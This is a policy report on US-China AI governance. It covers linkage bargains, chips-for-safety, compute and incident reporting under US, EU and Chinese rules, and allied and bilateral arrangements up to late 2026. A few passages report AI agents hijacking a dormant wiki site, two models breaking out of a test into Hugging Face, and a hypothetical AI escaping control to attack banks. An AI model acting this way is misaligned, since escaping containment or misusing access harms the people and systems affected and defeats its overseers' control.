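The former German chancellor Helmut Schmidt said that no country could give up the euro without severely damaging its own economy. By contrast, a state that had agreed only to exchange compute reports could stop within a day, and it would lose little more than the reports it received in return.

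The euro area also had an institution, the European Central Bank, that could act without a new treaty. In 2012 the bank promised to do whatever it took to preserve the currency, and investors calmed down. But if an American report appeared false, no AI institution would have the money or authority to keep China in the agreement while the two sides resolved the dispute.

Europe also had time. More than four years passed between the start of the crisis and the start of common bank supervision. In Gan's main example, a state that cheats on a mutual pause can catch up with its rival within a year. Governments could not take as long as Europe did to repair a partial agreement if its first failure might be decisive.

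Finally, the members wanted each other to recover, because a collapse of the Greek or Spanish banks would have hurt German banks and exporters. Washington and Beijing may each see the other's crisis as an opportunity. But an accident that threatened both, such as an AI system that escaped control and attacked banks, could give them a similar common interest.

Governments could create some of these conditions on purpose. Plan A, for example, suggests data centres in third countries, which would be expensive to abandon. But a deal that includes them is no longer very narrow. Mengesha also concludes from the speed of AI that governments should set up ways to coordinate before a disaster, because they may not have time to learn from one.

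### How a wider bargain could help

Linking AI to other issues can help governments reach a deal. Suppose a reporting duty would leave the United States better off by 5 units and China worse off by 3, while a tariff cut would leave China better off by 4 and the United States worse off by 2. China would refuse the reporting duty on its own, and the United States would refuse the tariff cut on its own. If they agreed to both, China would gain 1 unit overall and the United States 3.

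Linkage can also make an agreement self-enforcing by raising the price of cheating. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied this in 1990 for companies that compete in several markets, and Giancarlo Spagnolo developed the theory further in 1999. Imagine that cheating on an AI deal would gain a state 10 and cost it 7 once its rival responded. The deal would fail by itself. The governments might save it by agreeing that a violation of the AI deal would also end a trade deal:

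| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Loss from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deal alone | 10 | 7 | Fails |
| Valuable trade deal alone | 4 | 9 | Holds |
| AI deal and valuable trade deal, linked | 14 | 16 | Both hold |
| Less valuable trade deal alone | 4 | 6 | Holds |
| AI deal and less valuable trade deal, linked | 14 | 13 | Both fail |

The valuable trade deal holds with 5 to spare, which more than covers the AI deal's shortfall of 3. The less valuable one has only 2 to spare, so linking it to the AI deal destroys a trade deal that would otherwise have survived. A state that cheated only on AI would gain 10 and lose 13 because both deals would end, so it would have no reason to do that. But cheating on both would gain it 14 for the same loss, leaving it ahead by 1.

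If one state cheats on AI but keeps its trade promises, the other can carry out its threat only by giving up a trade deal that still benefits it, so it may not follow through. Let q be the probability that it does. With the valuable trade deal, the cheating state expects to lose 7 + 9q, which is more than 10 if q is greater than one third. The threat can therefore deter cheating even if it isn't certain to be carried out.

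Two other problems are specific to AI. The gain from cheating may grow as states acquire more compute. If that gain started at 10 and rose by 1 every six months, even the valuable trade deal could support the AI deal for only a year. After that, both would fail unless the governments had separated them. Many AI violations are also hard to verify, so false accusations are more likely than in trade, and under a linked agreement a single one about a data centre could start a trade war.

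The example also shows that a hotline or a modest reporting duty may hold without linkage, while a training cap is much more likely to need it.

### Chips for safety

The best-known proposal of this kind is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that Washington should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024 (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026). His account suggests that the interest came mainly from the Chinese side. At talks in Geneva that year, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Some of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed contain a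 milder version, which would reward members with access to AI technology.

Chips are an attractive concession because Washington controls them and Beijing wants them. They could replace the tariff cut in the earlier example, but Washington would probably be more reluctant to give them up, because they could help China catch up. Suppose the chips are worth 4 to China and supplying them harms the United States by 4. If China were certain to keep a safety promise worth 5 to the United States, the United States would gain 1. If Washington saw only an even chance that China would keep it, the promise would be worth 2.5, and the United States would lose 1.5 on average. Delivered chips are easy to count, but Americans would have difficulty checking many safety measures inside a Chinese company.

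Chips can also increase the temptation to cheat. In the linkage example, China would gain 10 by cheating on the AI deal and lose only 7. If cheating also ended chip deliveries, and that made China lose another 5, the total loss of 12 would be enough to deter it. But China would keep the chips it had already received, and if they raised its gain from cheating to 13, the deal would fail. Lower tariffs on farm products or clothing would not raise that gain, so it is better to link an AI deal to ordinary trade than to chips. Supervised access to American data centres would also avoid the problem.

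These objections are weaker for chips that the United States would sell anyway. Washington already considers some licences case by case, and if it approves a sale, it might as well ask for a promise in return. The promise should be easy to check, such as a commitment to report where the chips are.

Singer spends little time on the details of the trade. He considers a "grand bargain" to broadly relax the competition in AI neither realistic nor desirable. He would rather have the two governments discuss how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. They would not share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts that can extract sensitive data. He thinks this has a better chance than in 2024 because China now invests more in AI safety. For example, Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder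 of Anthropic, described its results as similar to his own company's.

Singer's approach avoids the main dangers of linkage, but if Chinese negotiators still care most about export controls, they may treat narrow talks as a favour to Washington and send people with little interest in the subject.

### What the Chinese side asks for

Several Chinese scholars also favour a limited start. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their views around the time of the presidents' meeting in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She proposed technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, discussions of terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on an earlier understanding that humans must control nuclear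 weapons, by adding more detailed rules and bringing in other nuclear powers. His approach is close to what Haas and Monnet would have recommended.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set more conditions. She wants both sides to exchange information about safety incidents and testing methods, and says China would not accept a passive role in reviews designed by the United States alone. She also objects to using AI security as a general excuse to restrict civilian AI, cloud services, open-source models or the movement of researchers. In the views the newsletter reported, none of these scholars demanded chips in return for cooperating on safety. But Cai's objection applies to much of American technology policy, so even her narrow agenda could bring the export controls back into the talks.

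Chinese officials tend to ask for a much broader agreement. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for a global framework based on consensus, with technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in 2025 that China was ready to discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations. MIRI supports an international agreement and selected encouraging statements, so the memo does not show how much China would concede in a negotiation.

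The two positions are compatible if bilateral talks are a step towards the global framework, but they conflict if Beijing insists on a UN process before it accepts obligations to Washington. Cai wants developing countries to have a place in AI governance, whereas a reporting deal between two rivals would work better if as few parties as possible received the reports.

### One institution or several?

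The Chinese officials' preference raises the question of whether AI needs one central institution. This is separate from the question of linkage, because a central body could deal only with AI, and two governments could tie AI to trade without creating a new institution.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international institutions to compare governance through one central body with governance through many separate agreements. The WTO handles most global trade rules, while hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own members, secretariats and meetings.

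A central institution can stop agreements from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of chemicals called hydrofluorocarbons to replace more harmful ones. But hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, which made them a problem for the climate treaties. Governments took almost three decades to amend the protocol to address this. Separate AI agreements could clash similarly if, for instance, a treaty to reduce the risks of very large training runs encouraged companies to release more small models that another treaty was meant to keep from terrorists.

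On the other hand, big negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 percent. A later round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to cut them by 38 percent. If frontier compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 2.5 times in eight months and about 37,000 times in 91 months. A deal between two governments should be much faster than one among 125 parties, but each additional issue would bring in more ministries and interest groups that could delay it.

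Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between broad membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A central AI institution might likewise have to weaken its rules or lose the states that matter most. Separate treaties would let a powerful state accept some rules and refuse others. In military AI, for example, states could negotiate separate agreements on testing standards, liability and limits on use.

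A failed central institution could do more damage than a failed small one, because it might discredit or block later proposals. Cihon and colleagues thought that a well-designed central body would be valuable, but that a badly designed one could be worse than a patchwork of separate institutions. They expected the patchwork to persist and recommended monitoring whether its institutions contradicted each other, worked together and filled gaps without central direction.

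A patchwork of agreements can come together on its own, as a general tariff agreement and many smaller trade treaties gradually did in the WTO, but that took decades. The early signs for AI are not very good. Xue Lan, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, said in April 2026 that the existing regional and bilateral agreements were fragmented and less effective than they should be. He is only one observer, but his view carries some weight because he works on the problem from inside China's system.

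### Evidence for each strategy

The case for starting narrow would become much stronger if the United States and China added a duty to an existing AI arrangement without a crisis forcing them to. It would be stronger still if the officials who ran the arrangement asked for the addition, because that would suggest that experience had created the demand. A serious incident would be another test. If both governments responded by sharing more information, a partial agreement might be able to deepen after a failure, as European agreements have. If they stopped reporting or blamed each other in public, the European pattern would look irrelevant.

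The case for a wider bargain would be stronger if narrow talks repeatedly broke down over the same outside issue, such as export controls or Taiwan, because more meetings about AI would then be unlikely to solve the problem. Supporters of linkage would also have to find another agreement valuable enough to sustain an AI deal as well as itself. A trade deal that both governments had kept through several serious quarrels would be a good candidate. If they instead linked AI to a deal that either side had suspended at the first disagreement, the governments would probably lose both.

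On present evidence, reporting is better suited to a narrow first deal, since governments would gain little by cheating and wouldn't need to settle trade issues first. A strict limit on training or research probably does need wider support. Governments could agree on reporting first and link a later limit to trade, but they should be careful with the details of the first deal because later agreements may copy them. Cihon and colleagues point out that the Montreal Protocol borrowed its system of targets and timetables from a convention on air pollution, and that the Kyoto climate treaty then borrowed it from Montreal. If the first AI agreement measures everything in FLOP, later ones may keep doing so long after better algorithms have made that measure unreliable.

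## What have national and allied reporting arrangements achieved?

By the end of November 2026, no published agreement required one state to report its computing power to another. The Council of Europe's AI convention comes closest among treaties, since it requires each party to report on how it is implementing it. Those reports don't have to cover chips or training runs, and parties don't have to apply the convention to national security.

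Existing reporting duties require companies to report to governments. These duties still matter for an international agreement, because a government can't pass on information it never collects. They also show whether even a modest duty survives a change in politics. Allied countries have added several arrangements of their own, all voluntary.

### The American rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closest to full compute reporting. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the government demand information from industry, and it created two duties:

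- Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to explain how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found.
- Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre.

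The reporting threshold for clusters was high compared with the one for training runs. It corresponded to about 100,000 H100s, but 12,500 H100s at full speed could reach the training-run threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. The government would have learned of a run on a cluster that small only from the developer, and would have had no separate report on the cluster to check the developer's account against.

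In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover companies' plans for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty less than 15 months after it was created. The Biden administration said it had collected some information from developers before then, but there is no public evidence that a report changed anyone's decision.

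Trump's reasons for repealing the order were mostly domestic. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform on the grounds that the order held back innovation. Competition with China was part of that argument, but the decision didn't depend on whether China had a similar rule. The reporting duty was also easy to cancel because a president had created it by executive order. If Congress had written it into law, Trump would have needed Congress to remove it.

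### The states step in

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

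New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, so the reporting duty has expanded from one state to three. But neither California nor New York requires developers to report planned training runs or the location of their clusters. Those were the parts of the federal rule most useful for an agreement on compute.

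What companies must report depends on how the law defines an incident. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so many worrying events don't qualify. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes a Reuters investigation, which reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site in spring 2026 and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the activity didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In September it began voluntarily publishing reports on unexpected behaviour, starting with six cases. A legal duty with a high threshold would probably still have let the company decide whether to disclose the hijacking.

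### What Brussels learns

The EU's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets the compute threshold or they learn that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the American one, so the rule should cover more models. Because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, the Commission may be notified months before the model is released.

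The notice alone shows little except that a model is large. But developers also have to keep documents that state the compute, the number of parameters and the energy used in training, which the Commission can request. The Commission can't use this duty to learn how many chips a company owns. The Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, and a laboratory that never sold a model in Europe could probably avoid reporting it.

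The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request technical documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines for inadequate safety measures can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

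The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received safety questions and about 20 received copyright questions. She confirmed in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

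It may struggle to do this often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), fewer than four for each of the ten companies. Virkkunen also admits that advanced models are getting harder to assess.

The first big test of the incident duty had a mixed result. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) recounts a complaint by Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, that the EU learned about the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if the formal notice came after the post, in which case the duty may have given officials useful details but didn't give them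 an early warning.

The EU's duty is still the best candidate for an arrangement that holds. It has a numerical threshold, a recipient with legal powers and penalties that would hurt a large company. It also survived deregulation in 2026, when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that states keep the commitments that demand least of them, since telling a regulator about a model takes much less work than redesigning a hospital's or employer's AI system.

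Outsiders can't yet tell whether every developer that passes the threshold reports it. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). With that list, researchers could check companies' declarations against their own estimates of training compute.

### What Beijing learns

China's rules have no compute threshold. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public has had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The filing includes a security assessment of the training data sources, blocked keywords and the model's answers to test questions. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

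Companies comply with China's filing system because they can't legally launch a covered service without filing. But the system's main purpose is to control content. A chatbot with millions of users has to file even if its model is small, while a laboratory doesn't have to file a far larger model that it uses only for its own research. Beijing therefore couldn't use the filings to tell Washington how many training runs above 10^26 FLOP Chinese companies had carried out.

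### Information that stays at home

The four main systems collect different information, and none of them routinely sends it abroad:

| Rule | What triggers it | What the regulator learns | Sharing with foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023–25 | 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster of 10^20 operations per second | Training plans, security, test results, and cluster locations and power | Generally confidential under the Defense Production Act |
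| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | That a model qualifies; training compute, design and test results on request; serious incidents | Possible with regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement |
| California's law | 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | The law names federal and state bodies as recipients, but no foreign ones |
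| China's filing rules | A public service that could influence opinion | Training data, blocked keywords and test answers | Officials must keep commercial secrets confidential |

Only the EU has an explicit legal route for sharing this information with regulators abroad. It could plausibly use that route first with Britain or Japan, since neither side has much reason to fear the other's regulators. Sharing with China or the United States would be much harder. An American company that expected its training plans to reach Chinese officials would lobby hard against having to notify the EU at all.

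The different thresholds are a smaller problem. Two governments that wanted to exchange reports could agree on 10^26 FLOP, because the EU already learns about every model above its own lower threshold. But since the revocation of January 2025, no US federal agency has had a general duty to collect such reports, and China would have to build a new system. The United States could still negotiate a reporting agreement, but it would first have to give an agency that duty again.

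### Voluntary reports to the OECD

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD created a way for organisations to report publicly on whether they follow the code. Reports cover seven themes, such as risk evaluation, security and incident management. Computing power isn't one of the themes, and there is no compute threshold.

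The OECD's online table shows who has reported. A count by year and country gives these totals:

| Country | 2025 | 2026, up to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| China | 0 | 0 |
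| Total | 25 | 35 |

The number of participating organisations rose by ten, and France accounts for the whole net increase. It held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of a simpler version of the framework in May. The new version aims to attract smaller organisations, which helps to explain why participants include a Paris transport operator and a South Korean preparatory school as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again, which is a decent rate for a system with no penalties.

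More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version (OECD, 2026), but only about 20 had done so by late November. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that had not. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but its *Inside AI risk management* gives a new date of 15 January 2027, so some organisations may simply be late.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation has answered every question and that its links work, but they don't verify that the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or failing to report for more than a year. Removal could embarrass a company that advertises its participation, but it wouldn't affect one that never joined. Meta, xAI and Chinese companies submitted no reports in 2025. Only organisations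 from eligible jurisdictions can take part, so the absence of Chinese companies may reflect the rules as much as a lack of interest.

The framework has therefore gained members without becoming more demanding. Participating companies describe what they do, and many had already published most of this information elsewhere. The framework passes Mengesha's less demanding test, whether an arrangement improves coordination at all, because answers to the same questions are easier to compare. But a government worried about a rival's secret training run could not use the framework to detect it.

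### The Seoul promises and the institute network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the total later reached 20. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company also promised to define the risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep those risks under control. Unlike the Hiroshima reports, the commitments have included a Chinese company, Zhipu.

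About a dozen companies had published such a framework by early 2025. This is better than one might expect from an unenforceable promise, but each company set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. The commitments suggest that companies share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including their home governments. American companies would then brief Washington and Zhipu would brief Beijing, so neither government would learn anything about the other country's developers through this arrangement.

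Governments also tried to cooperate on technical work themselves, through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. The members jointly tested AI models to learn how differences in testing methods affected the results, but they did not take on any duty to report their companies' models or compute to each other.

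In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two leading members had already dropped the word that year. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Because national priorities changed before the network did, this too looks more like the result of domestic politics than of a failure to coordinate.

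The narrower purpose may have helped the network survive a US government hostile to AI regulation. It could also be useful later, because a limit on capability would need tests that rival governments accept. Ten members who can reproduce each other's results would be a good start on those tests, although they would have to persuade China to trust methods it had no part in designing.

### Pax Silica

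The most ambitious allied arrangement concerns supply chains rather than safety. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to reduce its partners' dependence on hostile suppliers and protect sensitive technology, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). More than 30 governments and economies attended its second summit in June 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, told them governments should not treat AI mainly as something to restrict, NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods* reports.

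On 15 November ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that the ten want to protect and calls protecting them a shared endeavour. It proposes five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. It does not require anyone to report compute. Four days after the signing, Trump told a meeting of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports.

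Pax Silica has quickly produced new texts, but it has not started any reporting. One of its projects might still help. In June the United States promised $50 million for PaxPass, a system that would verify cargo and speed up trusted shipments of AI goods. Customs officials would use it to move chips faster, but its records of which chips went where could also supply a chip registry if the governments decided to use them that way.

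Gaps in membership are another weakness. Taiwan and the Netherlands, both essential for tracking chips, did not sign in November. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) explains that the Dutch government hesitated to join an American initiative that bypassed the EU. A later report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, however, lists the Netherlands as a participant in Pax Silica. By April 2026, Sweden and Greece had joined, but the EU as a whole had not.

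Missing coordination explains much of the problem here. Calcara and Meyers say that both the Biden and Trump administrations consulted allies too little about AI and national security. In its last months, the Biden administration put forward chip export rules that sorted countries into tiers and gave Poland, Portugal and Greece stricter terms than some of their EU partners. The EU feared that this would split its single market. The Trump administration withdrew the rules, but European leaders now worry that any part of American policy could change in a deal with China. That worry gives them a reason to be careful about what they report to Washington.

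European governments also disagree with each other about China, so more tactful American diplomacy would solve only part of the problem. Pax Silica could also backfire. Calcara and Meyers say export controls have accelerated China's efforts to make advanced chips. If Beijing sees the group as a more organised version of those controls, it may become more secretive about its computing power, though there is no direct evidence of this yet.

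### Could a strict rule spread without a treaty?

Even if governments can't agree, companies may follow the strictest rule everywhere because it is cheaper than running several systems. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rule comes from the EU. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes two forms of the effect, one in which companies apply EU standards to all their products and another in which other governments copy the EU's law.

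Apple and Google adopted the standards of the EU's 2018 data protection regulation for their worldwide markets, and the regulation inspired laws in California and Brazil. Bradford's explanation applies only if companies find the European market hard to abandon and find it expensive to treat Europe differently from everywhere else.

Large AI models seem to meet the second condition well. Training one is so expensive that a company does it once and can't do a separate run for Europe with better safety tests. The documents it prepares for the EU therefore describe the same model that it sells in the United States. The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories of its voluntary code of practice for these models, so the main American developers have at least started to organise their work around the EU's rules.

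A company that complies with EU law could already draw on that work for nearly half of a Hiroshima report. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the new Hiroshima questions with the EU's requirements. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by two CeSIA staff, reports that 80 percent of the questions concern something the EU regime covers, and that 58 percent of these show strong or partial alignment. Together, these figures imply that about 46 percent of all the questions align at least partly, though "partial" alignment may leave a company with a lot to write.

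Companies sometimes ask for common rules. *Japanese, U.S. Biz Leaders Call for AI Governance Cooperation* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that in October 2026, American and Japanese business leaders who wanted to avoid a fragmented market urged both governments to base AI risk management on the Hiroshima process. They also asked the two countries' AI safety institutes to cooperate. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP remained in use after the order that introduced it ended, because California wrote it into law. Governments can evidently copy a reporting rule without a treaty, even after the government that introduced it has abandoned it.

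Crum doubts that the AI Act will be as influential as the EU's data protection rules, for three reasons. The risks of AI are much less certain than familiar risks such as breaches of privacy. Companies may want regulation because it makes customers trust their products, so they may need less pressure from Brussels. A few large companies may also not come to dominate the AI market as they did much of the internet. Crum also finds the Act procedural and open-ended, which makes it harder to copy as a finished standard. He expects countries, including those in the EU, to watch each other's experiments and borrow what works.

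Crum wrote in August 2025, a year before enforcement began, so he was predicting the Act's effect rather than measuring it. But some of what happened before and since supports him. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Apple delayed some AI features in Europe, and Meta withheld some of its models there. This shows that companies can release a product in some markets and not others, even though they can't train it separately for each market. A developer that disliked the EU's rules could train its model as it wished and sell it to Europeans later or not at all.

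A more basic limit of compute reporting is that a company's notice about a training run informs only the government that receives it. When a company improves its safety tests to satisfy the EU, Americans and Indians benefit too. The Brussels effect can spread habits such as estimating compute before training or keeping a record of incidents, but companies have no commercial reason to send their reports to a rival government as well, so sharing them still requires negotiation.

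The EU might nevertheless become useful as a neutral recipient of information about AI models. It sends questions to both American and Chinese developers, which neither Washington nor Beijing can easily do with the other's companies. If both sides kept selling advanced models in Europe, the Commission could in time gather comparable figures on the largest models from each and use them to check both sides' declarations. This would work only while both sides valued access to the European market more than they feared leaks, and it would miss military projects and unreleased models.

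## What have the United States and China agreed, and has it held?

The United States and China made five arrangements on AI between May 2024 and November 2026. The only documented uses of these arrangements are two meetings.

| Arrangement | Written text | Duty | Who runs it | Documented use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Separate statements | Talk | White House and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | One round |
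| Human control of nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Each government's account of the presidents' meeting | Limit, with no checks | Nobody | None that outsiders could observe |
| AI dialogue, May 2026 | Official statements | Talk | US Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice premier | One round, in September |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Each government's summary of the summit | Notify, but about what is undefined | Not announced | None |
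| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | None published | Limit, by one official's account | Nobody | None |

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI at their San Francisco summit in November 2023, according to Fudan University. When the two teams met in Geneva in May 2024, they largely talked past each other. Afterwards the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. Judging by Singer's account of who attended, each team probably wanted something the other had no power to grant. American technical experts couldn't lift export controls, and Chinese diplomats were poorly placed to discuss how to test a model.

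The two governments didn't hold another official round for 28 months. Biden was still in office for the first eight of them, so the change of president explains only part of the gap.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The statement required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let software launch nuclear weapons. Neither has a way to check what the other's command systems would do in a crisis. The statement also doesn't cover the software that warns of an incoming missile, which could influence a president's decision without making it. By the standard of Downs and colleagues this is a shallow commitment, although Sun Chenghao and others see it as something to build on.

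### Trade negotiators take over

The dialogue resumed after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump.

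The two sides disagreed about why they were meeting. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to be the main topics. Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference that month.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) gives trade and AI equal weight, while Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchanges as part of economic and trade consultations. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News calls this the first AI dialogue and says He and Bessent led it.

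Putting trade negotiators in charge solves one problem with the Geneva talks but creates two others. Bessent and He can discuss tariffs, chips and AI together, and both have direct access to their presidents. However, neither man's ministry specialises in testing AI models, so they need technical staff to settle what counts as an incident. Beijing also can't be sure that a promise from Bessent would bind the officials who matter most to Chinese companies, because the Commerce Department writes the American chip rules and Bessent has publicly described differences between the Treasury's views on them and those of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

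### One agreement, two texts

After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, each government published its own summary. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two items but calls the technology AI. The dates also differ slightly, since the White House wanted the next meeting by November and China wanted it in November.

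According to the White House, the two sides had also agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Disagreement over the name would be harmless in a statement of goodwill but could cause trouble where there is a duty to notify. If a Chinese official believes the channel is for AI incidents and an American official believes it is only for superintelligence incidents, they may disagree about whether a hack by an ordinary commercial model should be reported through it. Neither government has proposed such a narrow reading, and a one-sentence definition would prevent it.

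The September deal was closer to what Washington wanted. At a briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter said China had favoured a broad, multilateral approach with ethical guidelines, while the new mechanism followed the narrower American idea of safety talks and alerts, and asked Guo whether China was changing its position. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Guo didn't answer directly. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Xinhua reports that he also linked the AI dialogue to the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" that both presidents say they are building. Beijing may therefore value the talks partly as proof that the wider relationship is sound, whatever they achieve on AI.

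Haste is another reason the September texts are so short. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been very tight and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

### What did the presidents agree in Shenzhen?

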